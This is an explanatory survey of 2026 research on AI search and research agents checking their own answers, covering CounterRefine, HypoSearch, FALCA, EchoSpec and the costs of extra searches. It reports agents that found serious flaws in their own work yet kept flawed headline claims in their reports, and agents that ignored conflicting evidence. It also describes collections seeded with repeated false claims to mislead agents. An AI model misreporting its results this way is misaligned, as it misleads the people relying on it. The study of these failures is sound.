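Two other papers describe similar behaviour. According to *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models often retrieve relevant evidence but answer from the previews without opening the pages, and these answers are more likely to be out of date. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), an agent that had to identify a molecule retrieved a list of 20 candidates that included the right one, but guessed without consulting it.

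### An objection raised and dismissed

An agent can also find the right objection, understand it, and keep its answer anyway. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 runs in which AI agents carried out research projects from the first idea to the final report. One agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, generated artificial "slip" signals and trained several models to classify them. No model exceeded 85% accuracy, so the agent reported that it had refuted the hypothesis it was testing.

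When discussing its results, the agent asked whether its artificial data might be harder than real data, which would make the models look worse than they are. This was the right objection, and the agent called it "plausible", but then dismissed it with three arguments that didn't address it. One relied on a pattern the agent had built into the data, and another on a comparison between two different kinds of model.

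The agent already had evidence for the objection in its own files and didn't need another search to reject the conclusion. An earlier version of its data, with larger slips, had produced 100% accuracy on the same task.

Another agent reported that a simple model for forecasting a building's energy use had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. In its own review, the agent wrote that the neural network was almost certainly broken and that the main finding was "uninterpretable". Its abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure. Retraining the network or adding a simple baseline would have taken little work, but the agent did neither.

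Fei and colleagues report that agents identified a serious flaw in their own work and left it uncorrected in 82.5% of the 800 runs. The agents had to review their reports as the last stage of each project, which in effect told them to look for problems. The percentage is less certain than the individual cases because an AI judge assigned the labels. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues treat this category as one of the less reliable ones. A question-answering agent might act on its doubts more often, since changing a one-line answer takes less work than fixing a flawed experiment.

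The problem also appears when agents analyze data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave agents biological data and then removed the evidence behind the original answer. Claude agents noticed the loss, but their answers still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit for the original conclusion. When the evidence instead contradicted the original answer, most runs that kept that answer never mentioned a conflict.

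Fei and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the surrounding software could reject a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. A similar rule might require a search agent to revise its answer or explain why a rebuttal is wrong. The second option is necessary because some rebuttals are wrong, but it would have let the slip report through, since that agent did write an explanation. A person or another program would have to check whether the explanation was any good.

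## What does a second search against the draft answer gain, and what does it cost?

A developer can build the second search into the software around an agent instead of relying on the agent to start it. The agent drafts an answer, the software searches again with that answer in the query, and a model then keeps or revises the draft. This needs no retraining, and the developer knows in advance how many extra searches it will take.

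### CounterRefine step by step

CounterRefine, the system that corrected the name of the Jerlov Award winner, first searches for the question and drafts a short answer from up to five excerpts. It then searches for the question again and for the question with the draft added. If the question asks who, where, when, which year or how many, it also searches for the draft alone. This brings the total to as many as 15 excerpts, or 20 with the extra search, before the software removes duplicates. In a second call, the model reads all the remaining excerpts and returns a decision to keep or revise the draft, a short answer, and one excerpt as evidence.

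The software then checks any revision against fixed rules. It keeps the draft if the model cited no evidence, if the new answer to a question about a date contains no date, or if the new answer shares too few words with the cited excerpt. "Annick Bricaud" could replace "Collin Roesler" because it is a short name that appears in the list of winners. The rules can't check whether the list is accurate.

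Huang and Deng tested the system on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, each with one undisputed answer. Compared with a single search and draft, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 67.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.3% to 73.1% with GPT-5. In the Claude run, the system changed 5.6% of its answers. It turned 180 wrong answers into right ones and 8 right answers into wrong ones, and the remaining changes didn't affect the score.

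The second search fixed about 11% of the wrong drafts and made 0.3% of the right ones wrong. If those two rates held on easier questions, the extra step would improve accuracy as long as fewer than about 97.5% of the drafts were right. In the earlier invented example, rejecting every rebutted claim improved accuracy only below 86%.

Not every improvement involved a rebuttal. One draft gave "1940s" as the date a politician joined the Muslim League, and the second search only narrowed it to 1942. The harmful changes came mostly from the system confusing related facts. When asked who appointed Mirza Hameedullah Beg as Chief Justice of India in 1977, it correctly named the president, Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed, in its draft, but switched to Indira Gandhi after finding an excerpt about the government behind the appointment. In another case, it changed the year of the boxer Manny Pacquiao's wedding from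 1999 to 2000 because of a messy timeline. Rules that compare words can't catch such mistakes, because the wrong answer does appear in the evidence.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from putting the draft in the query. Huang and Deng compared several versions on 300 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions usually require combining two documents. With Claude, the single-pass system got 70.0% exactly right, while the full system and a version that used only the original question in its second pass both got 76.0%. With GPT-5, the latter two both got 71.7%. Simply having the model reconsider its answer produced 74.7% with Claude and 72.0% with GPT-5.

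But this comparison could hardly have shown whether a better query helps. Each question came with a fixed set of ten paragraphs, and the first pass could already keep all ten, so a second search had little or nothing new to find. A fairer test would use live web search and give both versions the same number of queries. SimpleQA also differs from the vinegar case because its questions have undisputed answers, so the system rarely has to deal with a retracted result that dozens of pages still repeat.

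### Searching for the claim and its opposite

In *Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas and Uzuner, 2026), a language model writes the opposite of a claim, and the system searches for both versions in Wikipedia, PubMed and Google. Another model then uses the retrieved sentences to label the claim as supported, refuted or something in between. The table gives some typical results and some exceptions.

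| Source searched | Claims | Model | Accuracy, claim only | Accuracy, claim and opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Scientific (SciFact) | Llama 70B | 55.0% | 60.7% |
| Google | Health (PubHealth) | Llama 405B | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| Google | Political (LIAR) | Qwen 2.5 | 40.2% | 40.8% |
| Google | Health (PubHealth) | Mistral | 49.6% | 48.8% |
| Wikipedia | Mixed (Averitec) | Phi-4 | 42.4% | 46.3% |
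| Wikipedia | Mixed (Averitec) | Llama 405B | 37.9% | 34.0% |

With Google, the second query raised accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, and the average change across all 20 was 1.7 points. With Wikipedia, accuracy rose in only 11 combinations, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. The Wikipedia counts exclude one row that looks like a copying error.

Google may have had an advantage because fact-checkers had already examined the claims in three of the four datasets, and the searches had no date limit. The opposite of a false claim resembles a fact-check's conclusion, so the second query may sometimes have found the article that supplied the correct label. An agent checking an old rumour would benefit in the same way, but the gain could well be smaller for a claim that nobody has checked yet.

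Some of the opposites the model wrote did not contradict the original claims. It turned "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" into a statement that 95% is not, which means the same thing. It turned a claim that vitamin B12 deficiency raises homocysteine, a substance in the blood, into one that a surplus lowers it, and both could be true. So the extra query was sometimes just a second attempt in different words. Biswas and Uzuner didn't compare it with an ordinary paraphrase, so their results have the same gap as CounterRefine's.

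The published formula for merging the results also keeps a sentence only if exactly one of the two queries found it, so it discards sentences that both found. Those could be some of the most relevant, which might explain a few of the losses.

### Pursuing several answers at once

Both methods start from one claim or draft and look for reasons to doubt it. By then, an agent may have put most of its effort into the wrong candidate. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Explore Before Committing* that about 78% of failed runs on the puzzle-like BrowseComp benchmark went wrong while the agent was still choosing a direction, compared with about 6% on GAIA, another benchmark.

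The HypoSearch system first decides whether a question has several plausible lines of inquiry. If so, a model proposes up to five hypotheses, and a separate search starts from each. A search can abandon its hypothesis if the evidence points elsewhere. A final model then compares the evidence from all the searches. It is instructed not to choose an answer just because most searches reached it, since several may have repeated the same mistake.

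For the vinegar question, the hypotheses might be a loss of 6 to 8 kilograms, a loss of about 1 kilogram, and no effect. Searching for evidence on each would be a good way to find counter-evidence without using negative words in the queries. It could still miss the retraction, because none of the hypotheses is about the trial's status.

On a small subset of BrowseComp, HypoSearch raised accuracy from 58.3% to 66.7% for Kimi K2.5 and from 46.7% to 60.0% for Qwen3.5-122B. Most of that gain came from searching more, since running five ordinary searches and taking the most common answer already produced 65.0% and 56.7%. All the scores are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that the subset has 60 questions, so with Kimi, HypoSearch's lead over voting would be one question. But HypoSearch used about a third fewer searches and page visits than voting.

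Zhou and colleagues see their approach as complementing checks on a finished answer. An agent could use several hypotheses to choose a draft and then run one search for evidence against it. Nobody has tested this combination on questions where the leading answer rests on a retracted source.

### What the extra work costs

CounterRefine increases the number of searches from one to three or four. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists web search at $10 per 1,000 calls, or one cent each, plus the usual charge for the text it returns. The two or three extra searches therefore cost two or three cents before the charge for text.

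The charge for reading search results can exceed the search fee. Anthropic's *Web search tool* gives an example in which one search for the mathematician Claude Shannon's birth date uses 6,039 input tokens (the word fragments that models read and that providers bill for). At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, these would cost 1.8 cents. If the agent continues working, the provider may bill for the same text again at each later step, though usually at a lower rate if it has stored the text from an earlier call. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool reduce this cost by letting the model filter results with code before reading them. But a filter that keeps only what looks relevant to the draft might also remove the rebuttal.

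According to the same documentation, questions about a single fact typically take one to three searches, and comparisons can take ten or more. Two extra searches may therefore double the cost of a simple question but add a fifth or less to the cost of a long comparison.

The delay depends on whether the searches can run at the same time. CounterRefine's searches can, because they depend only on the question and the draft, so the user would wait for roughly one search and one model call. HypoSearch ran searches in parallel, and its average time per question rose from 238 to 294 seconds while its searches and page visits more than tripled, from 42 to 139.

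### Agents that search too much

More searching soon stops improving accuracy. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, let the model o4-mini search between zero and 19 times per question. Half of the questions were unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Allowing one search raised overall accuracy from 57.4% to 59.9%. Accuracy was 60.9% with three searches and 60.1% with 19. The computation used per correct response, measured in tokens, rose from 722 to 9,120.

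Searching also made models less likely to abstain when a question had no answer. Across nine models, it raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Abstention depended heavily on what the models found. Six models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the relevant documents indicated that the question was unanswerable, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support an answer. This is a point in favour of disconfirming queries, which might find more documents indicating that a question is unanswerable. But adding artificial documents of this kind to the collection increased abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because they ranked too low for the models to find them.

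Xie and colleagues also estimate that models searched 70.5% more than necessary on questions they got right. They counted a search as unnecessary if the model would have given the same correct response without it, so every check that confirms a correct draft counts as unnecessary. But an agent has to decide whether to search before it has confirmed its draft, and a thorough search that finds no rebuttal is good reason for more confidence in the answer. The estimate is therefore useful for finding pointless searches, but it would be a poor target for an agent that is supposed to check its answers.

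An agent looking for rebuttals also needs to know when to stop searching. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), researchers replaced search results with paragraphs about other questions. Every model whose judgements they recorded called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most of the models kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of questions. When forced to answer at that point, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of 284 questions.

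Stating the stopping rule in the prompt helped only partly. Enforcing it in software worked better and raised Haiku's overall success rate from 50.1% to 59.8%. Only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without being told to. A retraction search that finds nothing is more informative than a broken search tool, but the same kind of limit would be useful there too. It would also keep the agent from continuing to search until it finds a false alarm.

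Repeating a check without new evidence is especially wasteful. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) compared three fixed rounds of checking with a rule that stopped checking when a round changed nothing. The fixed rounds took 2.4 times as many model calls. More than 30% of the claims were still unresolved at the end of 85% of the fixed-round runs, compared with 77.5% of the runs under the stopping rule. In most runs, the second and third rounds tested the claims against the same material as the first.

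### Agents that stop too early

Other agents leave most of their search allowance unused. Gemini 2.5 Pro used about 14 of the 100 searches it was allowed per BrowseComp question in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Raising the limit from 10 to 100 increased accuracy from 10.3% to 12.6% and the average cost from 5.2 to 9.9 cents. Keeping the limit at 10 but showing the agent how many searches it had left produced 12.8% accuracy for 6.8 cents. These scores are very low by current standards, but they suggest that an agent can gain as much from planning its searches as from having more of them.

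Stopping early is riskier when somebody else controls the order of the results. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on websites that steered them towards particular products. On its hardest tasks, all 50 failed runs of GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought an acceptable product instead of the best one. An agent that accepts the first plausible claim about vinegar makes a similar mistake. Requiring it to search for evidence against its draft answer would at least make it look past the first page of results that support that answer.

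### When does a check pay for itself?

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, propose that a model should use a tool only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. For a check on a draft answer, this means

accuracy gained × cost of a wrong answer > cost of the check.

Suppose a check costs 2 cents and adds 2.8 points of accuracy, the disconfirming search's lead over the neutral one in the invented example. Each additional correct answer then costs about 71 cents (2 cents divided by 0.028), so the check pays for itself if a wrong answer costs the user more than that. Similar calculations for the systems above give a rough range for this break-even cost.

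| Change | Accuracy gained (points) | Extra cost per question | Pays if a wrong answer costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 2.8 | 2 cents | 71 cents |
| CounterRefine, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.0 | 2–3 cents | 50–75 cents |
| CounterRefine, GPT-5 | 5.8 | 2–3 cents | 34–52 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, limit raised from 10 to 100 | 2.3 | 4.7 cents | $2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, limit of 10 made visible | 2.5 | 1.6 cents | 64 cents |
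| HypoSearch, Kimi K2.5 | 8.4 | about 97 cents | about $12 |

The HypoSearch row uses a price of one cent for each search or page visit. That row and the CounterRefine rows leave out the cost of reading and writing text, so their true thresholds are higher. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so the table isn't a ranking of the methods.

The user's waiting time can cost more than the search itself. If that time is worth $20 an hour, a ten-second delay costs 5.6 cents. Adding this to the 2 cents in the invented example raises the threshold from 71 cents to about $2.70. The delay matters much less if the agent is working in the background.

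The rule also treats all wrong answers as equally bad. In the invented example, switching from the neutral to the disconfirming search corrected 100 more false claims per thousand but rejected 72 more true ones. If repeating a false claim costs V cents and rejecting a true one costs W cents, the check pays when

0.100 × V − 0.072 × W > 2.

When V and W are equal, the threshold for V is again 71 cents. If rejecting a true claim is half as costly as repeating a false one, the threshold falls to 31 cents. But if it is more than about 1.4 times as costly, the search does harm even when it is free. This could easily be true of an agent that talks patients out of an effective treatment.

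### Which claims should trigger a check?

The value of a check depends heavily on how likely the draft is to be wrong. If CounterRefine always fixed 11% of wrong drafts and spoiled 0.3% of right ones, as in the Claude run, it would raise accuracy by only 0.3 points on questions where 95% of the drafts are right. At 2 cents per check, a wrong answer would have to cost nearly $7 to make checking every draft worth paying for, compared with 50 cents on SimpleQA. Checking every draft is therefore hard to justify for arithmetic, definitions and other settled facts.

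Models are not very good at deciding when to search. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to describe people, places and other subjects from real chat logs. It scored 0.85 without searching, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.85 when it decided whether to search. Picking the better of the two answers every time would have scored 0.94. Part of that gap is luck, since no agent can see both answers in advance, but searching clearly made some good answers worse. With another model, GPT-OSS-120B, 32% of the highly accurate answers got worse after a search, while 44% of the weaker ones improved.

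A small classifier that reads a model's internal state was usually better than the model itself at predicting when the model needed help. Predicting whether a search would help was much harder. HypoSearch was slightly more accurate when it used its own test for when to branch (66.7%) than when it always branched (63.3%). That is a difference of two questions if the subset has 60, and the test saved only about ten searches and page visits per question.

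A developer could instead use the type of claim to decide when to run a second search. Medical claims are good candidates because mistakes can do serious harm. Xie and colleagues likewise suggest that an agent can stop early in casual conversation but should search longer for a medical diagnosis and exhaustively for legal research. When the stakes are high, even a small gain in accuracy justifies the search fees, provided the agent doesn't reject too many true claims.

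Contested claims are harder, because a rebuttal probably exists whether or not the claim is true. The agent should run the search but keep its draft unless the evidence against it is strong, as CounterRefine's decision step does.

The agent should look for independent evidence and newer figures when a claim is new, and check whether the source has been retracted or corrected when the claim is older. A week-old paper is unlikely to have a retraction notice yet, whereas the Wansink paper that ChatGPT recommended had been retracted for more than nine years. Anthropic says that Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it concerns established facts. That rule is sensible for prices and election results, but a claim's age is a poor guide to whether it has been withdrawn.

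The best time to run a second search may be when a claim rests on a single source. An agent can often recognise such a claim by following the links or study names on the pages it has read, as with the three vinegar pages that all led back to the same trial. If the source is a scientific paper, the agent can look it up in the Retraction Watch database without paying for a web search. The check then costs so little that it is worth running even when a wrong answer would cost only a few cents.

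## How can an agent be trained to search against its own answer?

A developer could train the agent itself to look for contrary evidence and respond sensibly to it, rather than add software that runs a second search on every draft. Training on a number game has changed how models test their guesses, but that game involves no documents. Two projects from late 2026 worked with real search agents. *FALCA* adds a second agent that tries to refute each candidate answer, and EchoSpec teaches an agent to keep searching beyond copies of a claim until it reaches the primary source.

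### Why rewarding right answers isn't enough

Most developers reward a search agent only for its final answer, so checking a draft that is already right earns nothing extra. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives the standard form of this reward, in which a run earns 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) argue that this rewards an agent for stopping at the first page that states an answer, and that this answer is usually right if the training documents contain few false claims.

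The reward is also the same for a wrong answer and an abstention, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Yang and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-7B with the method behind Search-R1. Before training, it abstained on 47% of questions whose evidence they had removed from the collection. Within 100 training steps, that share fell to between 3% and 14%.

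Another problem is that training on the final answer alone rewards lucky guesses. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle in which a red cylinder is under one of four cups. An agent that has lifted two cups without finding it can guess between the other two, and half the time it gets the same reward as an agent that lifts a third cup to make sure. Across three models and three sets of visual puzzles, this training lowered average accuracy by 1.0 point with one method and 5.1 points with another.

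They then rewarded the decision to continue or stop. In the cups puzzle, guessing scored −7.42 whether or not the guess was right, and lifting another cup scored 0. Training with this kind of reward raised average accuracy by 17.1 points. The agents stopped later, but their individual steps were no more informative than before. The method also needs a simulator that can compute exactly which answers the evidence still allows, and nobody can do that for the open web.

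Search agents also tend to stop early. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier test, SeekBench, in which 76.5% of runs had agents trained by reinforcement learning answering before they had enough evidence. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) finds that agents are less accurate in runs where they skip searching or repeat the same query.

Part of the difficulty comes from how the training compares runs. In a common method called GRPO, the model tries each question several times, and each try gets the score

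advantage = (reward of this try − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt in a group (the set of attempts at one question) fails, or every one succeeds, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. This happened in about 66% of the groups in *FALCA*'s training. In those groups, an attempt that found a strong rebuttal but ran out of time counted the same as one that never looked for a rebuttal.

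### A Searcher and its Falsifiers

*FALCA* splits the work between two roles, both filled by the small model Qwen3.5-4B. The Searcher looks for evidence and keeps a list of the question's conditions and the candidate answers. From time to time it compresses its notes into a summary, and the software then starts a separate Falsifier for each candidate. The Falsifier receives the question, the summary, the conditions and one candidate. It must search for refuting evidence before supporting evidence, and it returns one of three verdicts:

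- **Reject** means that the evidence contradicts a firm condition, or that the candidate is the wrong kind of answer.
- **Survive** means that direct evidence supports the key conditions. Failing to find a contradiction isn't enough.
- **Uncertain** means that the evidence is missing or indirect, or comes only from search previews.

The report also lists the conditions that are still open, along with suggestions for further searches. The software adds the report to the Searcher's notes, and the cycle repeats until the Searcher gives a final answer.

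In one run, the question asked for a sportsperson who met several conditions, and the Searcher proposed Joseph G Abraham. The Falsifier found that Abraham failed two of them, because he was born after India's independence and won his gold medal in Guangzhou, which is not a capital city. It suggested in its report looking for Indian gold medallists born before independence, and the Searcher then found the right answer, Tulsidas Balaram. The suggestion mattered as much as the refutation, because rejecting Abraham alone would not have answered the question.

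A Falsifier is not fully independent, because it reads the Searcher's summary. If the summary misstates a condition, the Falsifier may test the candidate against the wrong one.

### Three levels of reward

The developers first collected runs of this procedure, kept those with correct answers, valid tool use and enough evidence, and trained the model to imitate them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using rewards at three levels.

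The first covers the whole run and is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The second covers a stage, which is the work between two summaries. If the agent first reaches the *j*-th intermediate fact in stage *h*ⱼ, the weight *w*ⱼ of that fact is shared equally among the stages since the previous fact:

R_stage = *w*ⱼ / (*h*ⱼ − *h*ⱼ₋₁).

For example, suppose two facts each have a weight of 0.5 and the agent finds them in stages 1 and 3. Stage 1 earns 0.5, stages 2 and 3 earn 0.25 each, and later stages earn nothing.

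The third level covers a single turn, such as one search. A larger language model scores each turn *s* as harmful (−1), neutral (0), useful (1) or critical (2), and the reward is

R_turn = (*s* + 1) / 3.

The judge considers whether the turn refuted an unsupported hypothesis or resolved a conflict in the evidence, so this is the most direct reward for disconfirming search in either project. Each piece of text that the model wrote then gets the combined score

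A = *c*₁ R_run / √K + *c*₂ R_stage + *c*₃ R_turn,

where K is the number of stages and the three weights *c* add up to 1. Dividing by √K keeps runs with many stages from collecting too much credit for one right answer.

Suppose the three weights are equal and each run has four stages. A critical turn in stage 3 of the successful run above scores (0.5 + 0.25 + 1)/3 = 0.58, and a neutral turn in its last stage scores 0.28. In a failed run that found the first fact in stage 1, a critical turn in that stage scores 0.50. A critical turn in a failed run can therefore score higher than a neutral turn in a successful one, which could not happen if the reward depended only on the final answer.

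However, training with this formula slightly encourages searches that accomplish nothing, because none of its terms can fall below zero and a neutral turn still earns a third of the maximum turn reward.

### What the training added

The scores below are percentages. DeepSearchQA and WideSearch-en measure how well the agent's list of answers matches the correct list, and the other three benchmarks measure accuracy.

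| Benchmark | Base model | With untrained Falsifiers | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 32.7 | 39.0 | 56.0 |
| GAIA | 65.0 | 62.1 | 72.8 |
| DeepSearchQA | 62.6 | 63.3 | 70.8 |
| xbench-2510 | 45.0 | 49.0 | 58.0 |
| WideSearch-en | 53.9 | 64.3 | 65.8 |
| Average | 51.8 | 55.5 | 64.7 |

Adding untrained Falsifiers helped on average but lowered the GAIA score by 2.9 points. The GAIA scores are consistent with a set of 103 questions, in which case the drop is only three answers. More than half of the average gain came from WideSearch-en, where agents compile long lists of facts and rarely have to rule out candidates. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the new way of organising notes rather than from refutation.

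Training produced a larger gain. As expected, it helped more on BrowseComp, whose questions list many conditions that an answer must meet, than on WideSearch-en (17 points versus 1.5).

Imitation alone raised the average from 55.5 to 60.5. Adding reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer left it at 60.1, so the stage and turn rewards seem to account for the rest of the improvement. Removing the Falsifiers while keeping the same search budget reduced the average to 52.8, close to the base model's score. This is good evidence that the full system depends on the Falsifiers' reports.

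It is less clear that the Falsifiers got better at finding rebuttals. *FALCA* describes the reinforcement learning as training the Searcher, and credits it with improving how the Searcher uses reports and redirects its searches. The Falsifier shares a base model with the Searcher but works in its own context. The main lesson may be that an agent needs training to respond well to objections, which would fit the earlier cases of agents that raised the right objection and then dismissed it.

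The new rewards also made the agent search more. The full version used 63.6 searches and 8.7 million tokens, while a GRPO-style version that scored 61.2 used 47.7 searches and 6.7 million tokens. At one cent per search, the 16 extra searches cost about 16 cents, and the score rose by 3.5 points. If the whole gain were in accuracy, each additional right answer would cost about $4.50, not counting the charge for text.

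These benchmarks suit a Falsifier because their questions, unlike most health questions, state in advance the conditions an answer must meet. A disputed health claim also rarely fails a condition as clearly as a medal won in the wrong city does. The reported results don't show how often the Falsifiers rejected a correct candidate, and whether such a search is worthwhile on contested topics depends on that rate.

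### How echoes hide the evidence

EchoSpec deals with a different obstacle, the repetition of a false claim. Yang and colleagues took questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles and identified the passage that settles each one. They then added paraphrases of one false claim, which they call echoes, and left the primary source in the collection. The agents could search up to four times, and each search returned three passages out of 21 million.

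One question was when the man William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. The man was William Randolph Hearst, and the right answer is 1887. Eight echoes gave the year as 1890. Search-R1 searched once, got three echoes, and answered 1890.

Across five base models and seven released search agents, eight echoes overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that had been right without them. Yang and colleagues call this percentage "deference". Even a single echo overturned 29% to 48% in the four models they examined most closely. Using a larger model didn't help. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 deferred 63% of the time, and the 7-billion version 61%. Search-R1 deferred more often than the model it was trained from, by four to five percentage points.

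The agents deferred to the echoes mainly because they never saw the primary source. In three models that Yang and colleagues studied in more detail, agents that retrieved the source deferred to eight echoes in 25% to 34% of cases, about as often as they deferred to a single echo. When they missed it, they deferred in 70% to 85% of cases. The echoes filled the top results and also led agents to stop searching early. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches on the clean collection and 1.91 or fewer with eight echoes, whether the echoes were true or false.

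When pages repeated the true answer, accuracy rose from 17–26% to 48–57%. The agents followed the repeated answer whether or not it was correct, so repetition could help or harm them.

### Five altered collections

EchoSpec trains an agent on altered copies of the document collection. Each alteration has a known effect on the right answer.

| Change to the collection | Right response |
|---|---|
| Add paraphrases of the primary source | Same answer |
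| Add echoes of a false answer | Same answer |
| Add echoes of the true answer | Same answer |
| Edit the primary source to state a different answer | The new answer |
| Hide the primary source and other passages that give the answer | Abstain |

The true and false echoes use identical text apart from the answer, so an agent can't learn to spot false ones by their style. A simple classifier based on their words could barely tell them apart. The agent also can't succeed by always rejecting repeated claims, because some are true.

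Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that sometimes occurs, and the base models rarely searched past articles that repeated a claim. To give the agent some experience of this first, Yang and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model a note naming the articles that lead to the answer, and recorded its searches. They kept runs that reached the primary source and answered correctly, and runs that abstained after at least three searches when the source was hidden.

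They also required the model to find each linking article's title in a retrieved passage before searching for it, unless the question already contained the title. Otherwise the runs would have taught the agent to guess names it couldn't have known. They then deleted the note and trained smaller models to imitate the 3,582 remaining runs. This warm-start alone reduced deference to eight echoes to 47%, and adding reinforcement learning reduced it to 29%. Reinforcement learning without the warm-start left it at 69%.

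### A penalty for wrong answers

The reinforcement learning uses four levels of reward:

- +1 for a right answer after retrieving the primary source, or for abstaining when the source is hidden
- α = 0.25 for a right answer without retrieving the source
- 0 for abstaining when the collection does contain the evidence
- −λ for any other response, with λ = 0.1

Suppose that the agent has retrieved the primary source and its answer has a probability *p* of being right. Answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average and abstaining earns 0, so the agent should answer only if

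*p* > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. If the agent hasn't retrieved the source, a right answer earns only 0.25 and the threshold rises to 0.1/0.35, or about 29%. Both thresholds are low. An agent that gives medical advice might need λ = 9, so that it abstains unless it is at least 90% sure.

Ordinary GRPO would make the choice of λ irrelevant. Suppose that three of six tries abstain and earn 0, and the other three are wrong and earn −0.1. The average is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of +1 and −1. If λ were 10, the scores would be the same. When Yang and colleagues tried ordinary GRPO, the agent soon abstained on 61% to 79% of the questions it could have answered. They therefore subtract the average but don't divide by the standard deviation.

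The agent also earns a bonus of 0.3 for retrieving the primary source and up to 0.15 for retrieving the articles that lead to it. The bonus is the same whether the agent then answers or abstains, so it encourages searching without changing the thresholds above.

Removing individual parts of the training shows what they do, although most of these tests used only one training run. Setting λ to zero barely changed deference but reduced abstention when evidence was hidden from 38% to 21%. Removing the retrieval bonus, or giving full reward to answers without the source, also changed deference by no more than about two points. Most of the improvement on false echoes therefore came from the warm-start and practising on altered collections, rather than from these details of the reward.

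### Filtering, forcing and training

The table compares EchoSpec with released agents and other defences on the same questions with eight false echoes. All the agents use or start from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Agent or defence | Deference | Found primary source | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 69.1% | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| No defence | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Warning in the prompt | 61.0% | 7.9% | 4.7% |
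| Removal of near-duplicates | 63.0% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| TrustRAG | 22.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% |
| MADAM-RAG | 48.4% | 7.0% | 2.8% |
| Search-R1, at least three searches | 55.5% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| EchoSpec | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% |
| EchoSpec with TrustRAG | 12.8% | 29.4% | 19.0% |

EchoSpec also reduced deference to 30.4% with a smaller Qwen model and 30.6% with Llama 3.1. Its accuracy is still very low, at about 17%, but these are hard questions for small models. The same agent answered only 27% correctly on the clean collection, so the echoes lowered its accuracy by about 11 points.

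TrustRAG groups similar passages and discards suspicious clusters. It defers less than EchoSpec but seldom finds the right answer. On the Hearst question, it removed the echoes and left nothing about when Hearst entered publishing, so the agent abstained. TrustRAG can also discard honest copies, and it reduced accuracy when Yang and colleagues added paraphrases of the primary source. MADAM-RAG, in which several models debate the retrieved passages, abstained on 76% of questions even without echoes. Both methods work only on pages the agent has already found, which explains why TrustRAG works better with an agent that searches further.

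Rewarding abstention didn't solve the problem by itself. The agent from *To Answer or to Abstain* gave the false answer in 58.6% of cases and almost never abstained when the evidence was missing. It often asked for another search instead, but doubling its search limit didn't make it less deferential.

Allowing or requiring more searches also fell short. Raising Search-R1's limit from four searches to eight had little effect because the agent still stopped after about two. Requiring at least three searches helped it find the primary source more often than EchoSpec did, yet it still deferred in 55.5% of cases. This qualifies the claim that the only difficulty is finding the source. Yang and colleagues report that the forced agents searched for the false answer and often sided with the majority even after retrieving the source.

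Search-R1 did something similar on a question about who wrote a song performed by Brandi Carlile. Tim Hanseroth's name appeared in the echoes, so the agent searched for him, found that he was a songwriter for Carlile, and gave his name, but the right answer was Phil Hanseroth. The agent trained with EchoSpec identified the performer first and then looked for the song's article. It had learned to check the steps of the question instead of collecting more facts about the proposed answer.

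Some of this skill depends on how familiar the writing is to the agent. The agent deferred to 19.0% of false claims written by the language model that had also written its training echoes, but to 38.8% of those written by a different model. Most of that gap came from questions on which the agent failed to find the source. Changing the search engine mattered much less, with deference at 29.4% for another engine that matches meaning and 25.1% for one that matches words.

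EchoSpec's caution means it answers fewer ordinary questions correctly. Across seven standard benchmarks, it answered 34.9% of all questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1. When it did answer, it was right 47.1% of the time, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1. Most of its refusals were sensible, since Search-R1 would have been wrong on 78% of the questions EchoSpec refused.

### The wrong target for a retraction

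EchoSpec rewards an agent for reaching the primary source, which in the vinegar example could be an old copy of the retracted paper. An agent trained this way might get past the news articles that repeat the result but stop at that copy. EchoSpec also edits the primary source during training, which teaches the agent to trust whatever the source currently contains.

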